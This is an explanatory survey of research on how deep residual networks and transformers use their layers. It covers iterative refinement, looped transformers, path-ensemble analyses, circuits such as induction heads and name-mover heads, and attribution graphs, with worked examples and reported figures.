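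They also looked at which images the late blocks helped. They called an image borderline if a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the prediction to or from the correct class. Over the last five blocks, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the next block corrected many of the borderline images, while the loss got worse on images that the network already classified correctly. On the test set, the overall loss rose after the last block.

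If the last block applies a general rule for improving a guess, running it again should help. The researchers ran it 20 extra times, scaling down its output because the activations otherwise exploded. With scaling, the training loss fell from 0.0012 to 0.0010, and accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. But only about 51 of the 10,000 test images were borderline, so the gain was roughly five images, and the test loss rose. The need for scaling also counts against the strongest claim, because the block as trained did not settle without it.

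Training networks to reuse blocks was harder than the refinement view suggests. When the later blocks in each stage shared all their weights, ResNet-110 did worse than a 38-layer network with a similar number of parameters. Giving each repetition its own normalisation settings fixed most of this, lowering the test error to 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network and 6.13% for an ordinary ResNet-110 with three times as many parameters. The later blocks could therefore apply nearly the same rule, as long as each had some settings of its own.

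### Falling loss in language models

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) repeated the cosine test on Pythia 6.9B with about 16 million tokens. At every layer, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time. It was far more negative than chance would explain, since only 5% of random pairs of vectors with the same number of entries had a cosine below −0.0006.

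Yet the cosine between an update and the gradient never exceeded 0.05 in absolute value, so at most 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along the gradient. The blocks do tend to lower the loss, but gradient descent is a poor description of their updates as a whole. The part of an update that doesn't lie along the gradient may prepare inputs for later blocks, serve other positions or have no effect on the answer.

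A more direct test is to measure the loss of the current guess at each depth. Brothers, Tien and colleagues (*Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, 2024) did this with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. They had it predict the last word of each of 330 English idioms. After each layer, they applied the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream and computed the loss on the correct word.

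The median loss fell almost without interruption from the first layer to the last, both for idioms the model completed correctly and for those it got wrong. For the correct ones, most of the drop came in layers 20 to 38. This is the clearest evidence that loss falls with depth in a language model on average, but it comes from one small model and one narrow task, and the paper calls it preliminary. Reading early layers this way can also mislead, for reasons covered in the discussion of lenses.

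Individual examples look much less like gradual refinement of one answer. For "every cloud has a silver", the top guess was "fish" from layer 6 to layer 22 and "lining" from layer 23 onwards. For "pie in the", the top guess went through "same", "midst", "pudding", "mouth" and "pie" before reaching "sky" at layer 38. For the one-word prompt "never", the top guess was "theless" for most of the network, and the right answer, "mind", appeared only after the last layer. The loss can fall throughout these changes because the correct word can gain probability long before it becomes the top guess.

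*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on Wikipedia text, using a lens trained separately for each layer. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of those early guesses. The paper calls this "guess-then-refine", but "refine" describes the change in the whole probability distribution better than the change in the top guess, which is usually replaced. A common word such as "the" is a sensible guess when the model has little information about the context, but a poor one later.

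Gupta and colleagues' work on multiple-choice questions also suggests that different layers do different jobs. In the first half of the network, the valid options (such as A, B, C and D) moved to the top of the ranking, and the later layers chose among them. To check this without a lens, they took the residual stream from a run on a sentiment question and put it into a run on a multiple-choice question at the same layer. The model still answered with one of the four letters when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a late one. Collecting options and then choosing among them do not look like one rule applied repeatedly, even if loss falls in both halves.

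### Models that repeat one rule by design

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, repeat the same update by design. A typical one has a few ordinary layers at the start, a core of several layers that it runs many times with the same weights, and a few ordinary layers at the end. Many designs also feed the output of the first layers into the core on every pass, which is called input injection. Neither repeating the core nor injecting the input guarantees that the state will converge.

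In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. Extra passes made the model much more accurate. On the ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 23% with 4 passes to 38% with 32. On GSM8K, it rose from 0% with one pass to between 35% and 42% with 32, depending on how strict the scoring was.

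At many tokens, Huginn's state settled at a fixed point. At some others it orbited, as at the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette, or drifted steadily in one direction. The same pattern appeared when the model started from different random states.

Convergence alone does not show that a model is refining an estimate. In an earlier training run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass. Its core therefore converged at once without refining anything, and its predictions were equally good after 1 pass and after 32.

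*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared four looped models on GSM8K questions by measuring how far each layer's state was from its value on the 128th pass. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use loops all settled quickly, and orbits and drifts were rare. Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model without input injection, kept drifting.

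In the models that converged, each layer of the core settled at its own fixed point, so the stream repeated the same cycle on every pass. The layers within a cycle did different jobs, in an order that often resembled the early, middle and late layers of an ordinary transformer. The repeated rule is therefore the whole core rather than a single layer. The guess also need not improve at every layer. In Ouro's later passes, the accuracy of the current guess fell in the early layers of the core and recovered in the later ones.

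Input injection helps convergence for a reason that a simplified update makes clear. Write the state after pass t as x_t and the injected input as e:

x_(t+1) = A x_t + B e + R(x_t, e)

where A and B are matrices and R is the nonlinear part. If R were absent, the starting state would contribute A^t x_0 after t passes. This dies away only if every eigenvalue of A is smaller than 1 in magnitude. Eigenvalues were a poor guide to how an ordinary transformer stretches small changes, but here the same matrix acts on every pass, so they do decide what happens in the long run. Without input injection, the plain residual update makes A the identity, whose eigenvalues are exactly 1.

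For example, looping block 3 of the worked network subtracts 3 from a on each pass, so a goes from 2 to −1, −4, −7 and so on. If B is correct, the loss falls on every pass, but the state never converges.

Blayney and colleagues tested the role of A by replacing it with a single number ρ in a small version of Parcae. They trained versions with different values of ρ on up to 16 passes and then ran them for longer. With ρ at 0.25, predictions stayed about as good as before, but with ρ at 1, the stream kept growing and predictions got worse. Since little else differed between the versions, this is good evidence that stability lets a looped model run safely for more passes than it was trained on. The experiment does not show that convergence improves reasoning, and Blayney and colleagues leave that question open.

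They also describe how cosine similarity can falsely suggest convergence. In randomly initialised pre-norm models without input injection, successive states can have a cosine similarity close to 1 even though the residual stream is growing without limit. As the stream grows, each pass changes its direction less, as happens with depth in an ordinary transformer.

The training method matters as well as the architecture. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained looped models with exactly five passes. They backpropagated gradients through all five passes in some models, which is the usual method, and through only the last two in others. They then ran the models for 64 passes. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25% in the models trained the usual way and by at most 2% in the others.

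A second test let each new token read only the final-pass states of earlier tokens, instead of the states from every pass. If the states have converged, this restriction should make little difference. It raised perplexity by 21% after the usual training and by at most 3% after the shortened training. A likely reason is that the usual training can fit the whole five-step path to the task, while the shortened training teaches the last steps to work from whatever state the earlier steps produce.

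Even in Huginn, tokens converge at different rates. Huang and colleagues counted a token as settled once its state changed by less than 2% on each pass from then on. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and a token's position in the text did little to predict when it would settle. Huang and colleagues also note that training at a single depth gives the best predictions at that depth, so a model can benefit from loops without converging. Repeating the same rule makes convergence possible, but whether it happens depends on input injection, normalisation and training.

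### Whether ordinary layers can be reused

Looped models show that repeating one rule can work, but they don't show whether ordinary models learn something similar. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) examined this question in tabular foundation models, which are transformers that receive a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows without further training.

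The researchers trained three small models: one with six different layers, one with a single layer, and one that ran a single layer up to six times. The single-layer model did clearly worse than the other two. The looped model performed almost identically to the six-layer model with about 20% of the parameters and the same amount of compute. For these prediction tasks, depth seems to matter mainly because it gives the model more steps, and the steps don't need to differ.

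This does not mean that the six-layer model had learned six copies of one step. The same study altered six existing tabular models and found that their layers were not interchangeable. Repeating a layer slightly improved some of the models, as refinement would predict, but swapping layers generally hurt, and skipping an early layer hurt most. The looping experiment was also small, and tabular models differ from language models in relevant ways. For example, language models have to store facts about the world, which may be a reason for them to have different weights at different depths.

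There is also some evidence from ordinary language models. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes rerunning a range of layers in models with frozen weights. The method blends old and new states to keep the stream stable, much as Jastrzębski and colleagues had to scale down their repeated block, and it produced modest but consistent gains in accuracy. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that the middle of the network is usually the best place to repeat layers, at least in models that gained layers during training. But Rezaei Balef and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues in which repeating a single layer severely damaged language models, even though the same models could lose some middle layers without catastrophic damage.

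*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) also reports improvements from repeating middle layers in frozen models, and explains them by treating the network as an approximation to a differential equation. On this account, repetition follows the equation's path more closely, but this holds only if each repetition takes a smaller step. In the worked network, two half-strength runs of block 1 follow its equation more closely than one full run, as the earlier Euler steps showed. Two full-strength runs take b from 1 to 4, far past the equation's value of 2.72, because they follow the equation for twice as long.

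A simpler explanation would fit the gains equally well. A middle block that tends to lower the loss a little may still do so when its input state is slightly further along than usual. This requires the block to tolerate unfamiliar inputs, but it does not require neighbouring blocks to apply the same rule or the state to be approaching a fixed point.

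## Ensembles of short paths

Every addition in a residual network lets information both pass through a block and bypass it. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) used this property to develop the path ensemble view, in which the network acts like many mostly short paths that depend little on one another. The paper appeared a year before the first transformer, and all its experiments used image classifiers.

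### Unrolling a network

The output of a three-block network is h_3 = h_2 + f_3(h_2). Substituting for h_2, and then for h_1, gives

h_3 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)) + f_3(h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)))

Veit and his co-authors drew a residual network as an exactly equivalent graph in which a signal either enters or skips each block. Each block doubles the number of paths, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths and n blocks give 2^n.

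The length of a path is the number of blocks it enters. With three blocks, one path has length 0, three have length 1, three have length 2 and one has length 3. With n blocks, the lengths follow a binomial distribution with an average of n/2, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. The main network in the paper had 110 layers grouped into 54 blocks. Its paths pass through 27 blocks on average, and more than 95% pass through 19 to 35. These figures come only from counting paths, so they hold for any 54-block network, trained or not, and do not measure how much each path contributes to the output.

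### Deleting and shuffling blocks in image networks

Veit and colleagues tested whether the paths depend on one another by damaging trained networks and measuring the error. For comparison they used VGG, an older design that has no skip connections and therefore only one path. On CIFAR-10, removing any layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing a single block from the 54-block residual network made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the effect was modest. A 200-layer network trained on ImageNet gave similar results. Their explanation was that deleting a block breaks half of the paths, whereas deleting a VGG layer breaks the only one.

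They then deleted several blocks at once. An ordinary ensemble, which combines the predictions of separate models, gets worse gradually as it loses members, and so did the residual network. Deleting ten blocks left only one path in 1,024 intact and raised the error from 6.1% to about 20%. With 20 blocks gone, performance fell severely. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly, even though it created paths that the network had never used in training.

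An ensemble would produce a smooth decline, but so would other kinds of network. Greff and colleagues attributed the same robustness to iterative refinement, so it isn't evidence for one view over the other.

### Which paths carry the gradient

Veit and colleagues also measured how much gradient reaches the input along single paths of the trained 54-block network. They ran a batch of images forward as usual. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient through the functions of k randomly chosen blocks and through only the skip connections of the others. Over 1,000 measurements for each k, the gradient shrank roughly exponentially with path length.

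"Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" estimates how much gradient comes from paths of each length by multiplying the average gradient magnitude at that length by the number of such paths. By this estimate, nearly all the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Because the estimate adds magnitudes, it assumes that gradients from different paths do not cancel.

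For gradients, unlike outputs, the expansion into 2^n paths is exact. If J_l is the derivative of block l's update, the Jacobian of three blocks is

(I + J_3)(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_3 + J_2J_1 + J_3J_1 + J_3J_2 + J_3J_2J_1

with one term for each path. The terms are still not independent, because each J_l depends on the state that reaches block l, and all the earlier blocks helped to produce that state.

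The researchers also trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active in each batch, which centred the path lengths on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% after ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that training does not need the very long paths, but it does not show that short paths work separately, because every batch still passed through 23 blocks in sequence.

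The short paths might also explain why the network survived deletions. Deleting d of n blocks leaves this fraction of the paths of length x:

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. With 10 of 54 blocks gone, about 34% of the paths through 5 blocks survive, along with 10% of those through 10 blocks, 1.5% of those through 17 and 0.04% of those through 27. Veit and colleagues conclude that many of the important paths remain, but this is true only of the shortest ones.

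### Why the paths do not simply add up

The weak step in the argument is to treat 2^n paths as 2^n separate contributions to the output. Wu, Shen and van den Hengel (2016), in *Wider or Deeper*, showed where this fails. The exact output of two blocks has three terms:

h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))

Getting four paths requires splitting the last term into f_2(h_0) + f_2(f_1(h_0)), which is generally wrong when f_2 is nonlinear. Suppose block 2 outputs x − 1.5 when its input x is above 1.5, and 0 otherwise. If h_0 is 1 and block 1 adds 1, block 2 receives 2 and outputs 0.5. It would output 0 if it received either part alone, so neither path accounts for the 0.5.

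An n-block network therefore has only n + 1 exact terms. Members of an ordinary ensemble compute their outputs independently, but a later block in a residual network receives the earlier blocks' outputs as part of its input. Veit and colleagues themselves say that residual networks are not strict ensembles.

Wu and colleagues accepted that gradients travel mainly along short paths and used this to argue for shallower networks. Their best design had 17 residual blocks and beat the 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet. It was also much wider, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

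The path sum is exact for the worked network because block 2 adds a constant and the other two blocks are linear.

| Path | Contribution to the final a |
|---|---|
| Direct, skipping every block | 1 |
| Block 2 | 1 |
| Block 3 | −1.5 |
| Block 1, then block 3 | −1.5 |
| The other four paths | 0 |
| Total | −1 |

Half of block 3's effect comes from the two-step path, in which block 1 doubles b and block 3 then reads it. The paths of length 0 and 1 add up to 0.5, which would give answer A, but the two-step path changes the answer to B. So even when the sum is exact and most of the contributing paths are short, a longer path can determine the output.

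In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the additive reading on two image networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 with 8 blocks and ResNet-34 with 16. They ran each network with every combination of blocks switched off, giving 256 versions of the first and 65,536 of the second. If these versions were members of an ensemble, adding or averaging their outputs should roughly reproduce the full network's output. The combined outputs gave the same top answer as the full network for only 0.6% of images in ResNet-18 and at most 2.5% in ResNet-34.

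An exact sum exists, but its terms are different. For blocks i and j, the joint term is the output with both active, minus the output with only i, minus the output with only j, plus the output with neither. Blocks 1 and 3 of the worked network give −2 − 1 + 0.5 + 1 = −1.5, as in the table. This procedure, called inclusion–exclusion, extends to larger sets of blocks and isolates what each set produces only when all its members are active.

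Yan and colleagues computed these terms and found that the average number of blocks in a term, weighted by the term's squared size, was about 5.0 in ResNet-18 and 9.9 in ResNet-34. They conclude that short paths do not imply simple interactions. But a term for k blocks combines 2^k outputs with alternating signs, so it grows with k even when the outputs are unrelated. If all the outputs were unrelated random numbers, the averages would be 5.3 and 10.7, close to the measured values. The large joint terms may therefore mostly reflect how erratically these networks behave with many blocks missing, rather than useful interactions among five or ten blocks. This objection does not apply to the failure of adding and averaging.

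Yan and colleagues also proved that, for smooth blocks, multiplying every update by a small number λ shrinks a k-block term at least in proportion to λ^k. Scaling ResNet-18's updates to a tenth of their size reduced the average from 5.0 to 1.1. But the network had already stopped working normally at half size, where its top answer matched the original network's for only 5% of images.

### Jets and other expansions

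Some later work tries to recover separate paths from nonlinear blocks. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) does this with jets. A jet of order k is a Taylor expansion around a chosen point, called the centre, cut off after the k-th derivative. It is treated as an operation on functions rather than on particular numbers, so researchers can expand a whole network without first choosing an input.

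For two blocks, the method replaces f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0)) with a weighted average of two jets of f_2. The jet centred on h_0 represents the path that skips block 1, and the jet centred on f_1(h_0) represents the path through both blocks. The remainder is the error in this approximation, so the paths plus the remainder always equal the original output.

For example, suppose block 2 squares its input, with h_0 = 1 and f_1(h_0) = 2. Its input is 1 + 2 = 3, so its true output is 9. The first-order jet centred on 1 gives 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the one centred on 2 gives 4 + 4 × 1 = 8. With equal weights, the two paths contribute 2.5 and 4, leaving a remainder of 2.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they contribute 4.5 and 0.8, leaving 3.7.

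Second-order jets remove the remainder in this example, because a square's third and higher derivatives are zero. Both jets give 9, so the weights alone determine how much of the 9 belongs to each path. A small remainder therefore does not make the division between paths meaningful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that expansions are not unique and warn that the remainder need not vanish at higher orders. They describe the method as a way to rewrite a network, not to approximate it. In a fully linear network, the remainder is zero and the terms can be rearranged into an exact sum over 2^L paths.

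They also compared the logits from some expansions with those of several GPT-style models on 100 sentences. The cosine similarity was high, often close to 1. But these expansions had only one term, or one term per block, and started from states that the full network had computed, so the results do not show that 2^L separate paths can reproduce a language model.

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derived a different expansion. If λ multiplies every update in a network of n blocks, then

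h_n = h_0 + λ Σ_i f_i(h_0) + λ² Σ_(i<j) f_j′(h_0) f_i(h_0) + terms in λ³ and higher

where f_j′ is the derivative of block j's update. In the first sum, every block receives the original input, so these contributions really are separate. The second sum covers pairs of blocks and measures how block j's update changes in response to what block i added. In the worked network, the only nonzero pair is block 1 and block 3, which gives −1.5.

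Dherin and Munn present this as a proof of the ensemble view but say the analogy is inexact because the paths share parameters. The formula supports the analogy mainly when λ is small. Ordinary networks have λ = 1, and the number of k-block terms grows roughly as n^k/k!, so the joint terms can outweigh the separate ones.

Dherin and Munn's experiments suggest that joint terms are useful. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 without normalisation, and training failed at 100 blocks with λ = 1. Setting λ to 1/n gave an accuracy of 87.5% at 100 blocks and 81.5% at 1,000. Setting it to 1/√n, which suppresses the joint terms less, gave 89.0% and 86.8% at the same depths. However, 1/n also weakens each block's separate contribution, so the joint terms may not account for the whole difference. They left transformers to future work.

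### How the paths change during training

The balance between short and long paths can shift as a network learns. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, modelled it with mathematics from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with random interactions. In their model of a network p layers deep, paths of length r have a weight proportional to

C(p − 1, r − 1) β^r

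The first factor counts the paths, and the second depends on β, which grows with the scale of the network's weights. In a deep network, most of the total path weight comes from paths whose length is near β/(1 + β) of the full depth. That is about 9% of the depth when β is 0.1, a third when β is 0.5, and two thirds when β is 2.

With a common weight initialization, β is below 1, so paths shorter than half the depth dominate at first. Once the short paths have learned most of what they can, the gradient from longer paths dominates and tends to increase the scale, which gives longer paths more influence. Littwin and Wolf observed the predicted growth in a ten-layer network trained on artificial data.

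Littwin and Wolf say that some of the analysis's simplifying assumptions do not hold in real networks, and that the network is not a real ensemble. The analysis does explain how a network could start out close to a shallow one and become deeper as it learns. It is less clear how much deeper networks become, because Veit and colleagues measured gradients after training and the dominant paths were still well under half the depth.

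There is now better evidence from language models. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much the update of one layer depends on the layer before it. For layers i and j, they computed

f_j(h + f_i(h)) − f_j(h)

and divided its length by the length of layer j's actual update. The result is 0 if layer j would add the same vector without layer i. For blocks 1 and 3 of the worked network, it is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

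In five Pythia models, OLMo 1B and Amber 7B, removing one layer at the earliest training checkpoint changed the next layer's update by, on average, 0.30 to 0.43 of that update's length, depending on the model. By the end of training, the average change was between 0.52 and 0.80. This is hard to reconcile with paths that depend little on one another.

Kim and Lim used inclusion–exclusion to extend the measure to up to six consecutive layers. The six-layer figure rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40. The measure can exceed 1 because it is not a share of the update. Alternating sums can also inflate these figures, as in image networks, so the results for pairs are easier to interpret.

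To test whether the joint part affects predictions, Kim and Lim subtracted it from the residual stream and let the remaining layers run. In all 35 combinations of model and number of layers, this raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. For three-layer sets in Pythia 6.9B, perplexity rose 809-fold, compared with twofold for the random vector. In Amber the gap was much smaller. A random vector is a weak control because most directions in a large stream have little effect on the model's predictions. A vector that the same layer had written on another input would have been a stricter control. Kim and Lim tested only consecutive layers, so dependence between distant layers remains largely unmeasured.

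### Averaging over layers

Liu and colleagues proposed that language models average over similar layers. This is a weaker version of the ensemble view, and it does not need independent paths. Suppose each of L layers contributes 1/L of the total update, and the layers' errors are unrelated to each other. The combined error then shrinks as 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the extra loss should fall as 1/L.

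To check this, they fitted a formula with separate terms for width, depth and training data to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a family of language models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. The depth term fell as L to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. In their small imitation networks, the exponent was close to −1 when the target changed randomly from layer to layer, and close to −3 when the target was smooth and training had converged. The Chinchilla exponent is much closer to the value for averaging than to the value for a smooth path, though Liu and colleagues cannot rule out other mechanisms that would give it.

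This ensemble has one member per layer instead of 2^L paths, so the objection about nested terms doesn't apply. It is also compatible with the strong dependence that Kim and Lim measured, because averaging requires the layers' errors, not their updates, to be mostly unrelated. The layers also don't all have to do the same job. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several groups of layers with different functions. Extra layers would then reduce errors within a group, but the groups would still have to work in a particular order.

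## Circuits of components that feed one another

If groups of layers have to work in a particular order, as Liu and colleagues suggest, then each group must pass something to the next. Researchers who study circuits try to identify what is passed. When they claim to have found a circuit, they are claiming that a small set of named components produces most of the behavior being studied, that these components have to act in a certain order, and that they can state and test what the intermediate result contains.

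In the worked network, blocks 1 and 3 form a two-step circuit, because block 3 reads the b that block 1 has doubled.

| Block removed | Final a | Answer | What the block itself adds to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | B | |
| Block 1 | 0.5 | A | 0 |
| Block 2 | −2 | B | 1 |
| Block 3 | 2 | A | −3 |

Removing either member of the circuit changes the answer to A, while removing block 2 does not. The order of the blocks also matters. If block 3 ran before block 1, it would read b as 1 instead of 2, and the final a would be 0.5, even with no block missing. Resetting the intermediate result, the doubled b, to 1 just before block 3 has the same effect on the answer as removing block 1.

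The last column gives each block's direct effect, which is what the block adds directly to the output. A component's total effect is how much the output changes when a researcher removes the component and lets everything after it respond. Block 1 has no direct effect on a, but the answer still depends on it.

### Reading and writing through the stream

Components in a transformer communicate by writing to the residual stream and reading from it. Elhage and colleagues measure the connection between two components by multiplying the earlier one's output weights by the later one's input weights. They call the product virtual weights because it acts like a direct connection, even between components many layers apart. In the worked network, block 1 writes along (0, 1) and block 3 reads along (0, 1), so their product is 1. Block 2 writes along (1, 0), so its product with block 3 is 0 and block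 3 reads nothing that block 2 wrote.

An attention head typically reads and writes only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream, so many pairs of heads can use different dimensions and not interact. A head uses the stream to compute a query at the current position and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. The match between query and key sets the attention weight, and the head moves a weighted average of the values. An earlier head can therefore affect a later one in three ways, by changing its query (Q-composition), its keys (K-composition) or its values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, and V-composition changes what it moves.

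The path ensemble view applies to attention if the attention weights are held fixed. A transformer without MLPs is then linear in its input tokens, and its logits split exactly into a sum over paths. Elhage and colleagues describe a model with a single attention layer as an ensemble in which one member predicts the next token from the current token alone, and one member per head adjusts that prediction using an earlier token. With two layers, the first can influence the attention weights of the second, and a sum that takes those weights as given leaves this influence out.

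### The induction head

The standard example of such an influence is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. A model with two attention layers can predict "Sally" as follows:

1. At the position of "Sally", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and writes information about "Aunt" into the stream there.
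2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head in layer two forms a query for "Aunt". The key at "Sally" now carries information about "Aunt", so the two match.
3. The induction head attends to "Sally" and copies it, which raises the logit of "Sally".

The second step uses the result of the first, so the smallest version needs two layers. This intermediate result also has a clear meaning, since it identifies the token before the current one.

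Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on a repeated sequence of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. The weights also supported the explanation. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, and by this measure the induction heads scored near the top on both matching and copying. The researchers don't treat this as proof, because a matrix whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular can have positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it supposedly copies.

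The wiring diagram was later corrected because of a software bug. The corrected version still shows the connection from the previous-token head, and also shows two of the induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The model gained little from V-composition, in which one head moves information that another has already moved. Someone who looked only at paths into the logits would conclude that heads contribute almost entirely on their own, and would miss that the first head helps determine where the second attends.

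### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped a much larger circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied sentences that mention two people, repeat one name and break off where the other name belongs. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 logits.

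They traced the circuit backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along chosen connections. The replacement came from the same sentence with three unrelated names. If the gap shrank, the connection mattered. The main steps they found were these:

1. At the second "John", early heads detect that the name has occurred before. Some of them are induction heads.
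2. At the end of the sentence, four heads read this signal and turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

They then tested what the early heads pass on. Changing the information about the position of the first "John" did at least 88% as much damage as patching the four middle heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions did less than 8% as much. So the early heads mainly pass on a position.

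The full circuit has 26 heads, including two that lower the score of the correct name. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the circuit kept 87% of the original gap. The circuit uses 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position, but its 26 heads are 18% of the model's 144. The researchers also left every MLP running, and the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

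A second test, completeness, removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compares the results. If the circuit contains everything relevant, performance should drop equally in both. It did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But a search for the worst case found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09 logits, so the circuit leaves out or misdescribes something important.

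Wang and colleagues used the circuit to guess where the model would fail. Because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

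### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are large units that do many unrelated things. Even at this level, *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. Individual neurons are often no easier to interpret, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts. Much circuit research has therefore moved to features, learned units that tend to respond to one recognisable thing.

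*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) obtained features by training a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for all of a model's MLPs. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Only a few features are active at a time. The model with the transcoder in place of its MLPs is called the replacement model.

To study one prompt, the researchers fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. They also add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder got wrong. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but only because the error nodes make it match. Every connection between features is now linear, so the input to a feature is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes:

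contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

An attribution graph shows these contributions, usually after the researchers have removed the less influential nodes.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a two-step path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, and from those and "capital" features to "Austin". It also had a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

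The researchers tested the graph in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate state affects the answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which criticizes judging substitutes by their outputs, grants that this check is partly independent because the answer comes from the original model.

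### How much the graphs explain

The replacement model does much better on some measures than on others. The most demanding test is to run it without error nodes. For Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer test model, the replacement then predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. They selected prompts that the original answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher on easier text.

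Two other scores measure how much influence in a graph comes from features instead of error nodes. The completeness score (unrelated to Wang and colleagues' test) is the average share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by how much the node influences the output. The replacement score is stricter and includes only influence that reaches the output from the input tokens without passing through any error node. If a computation has three steps and 10% of the input at each step is error, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is 0.9³, or 0.73.

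For one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Much of the difference in replacement may come from path length, since the cross-layer design merges repeated steps. On another prompt, the cross-layer design reduced the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter graphs are easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that they can hide steps that the original model takes.

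The graphs were checked against the original model by removing features one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean identical ordering. One layer after a disturbance, the direction of its effect in the prompt-specific replacement model was similar to that in the original (a cosine of about 0.8), but the errors grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence about nearby steps than about long chains of steps.

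Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the cases they published are successes, and that these capture only a small part of what the model does. In one failure, the prompt was a disguised request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led the model to refuse.

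Progress on these scores in 2026 has been modest. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a new way to share active features among layers. Over 100 prompts, it raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 compared with choosing a fixed number of features at each layer. Fidelity can be much higher on narrow tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched the original's top token 98.7% of the time on the study's own prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends attribution graphs to image generators, where the median rank correlation with ablations was between 0.57 and 0.69.

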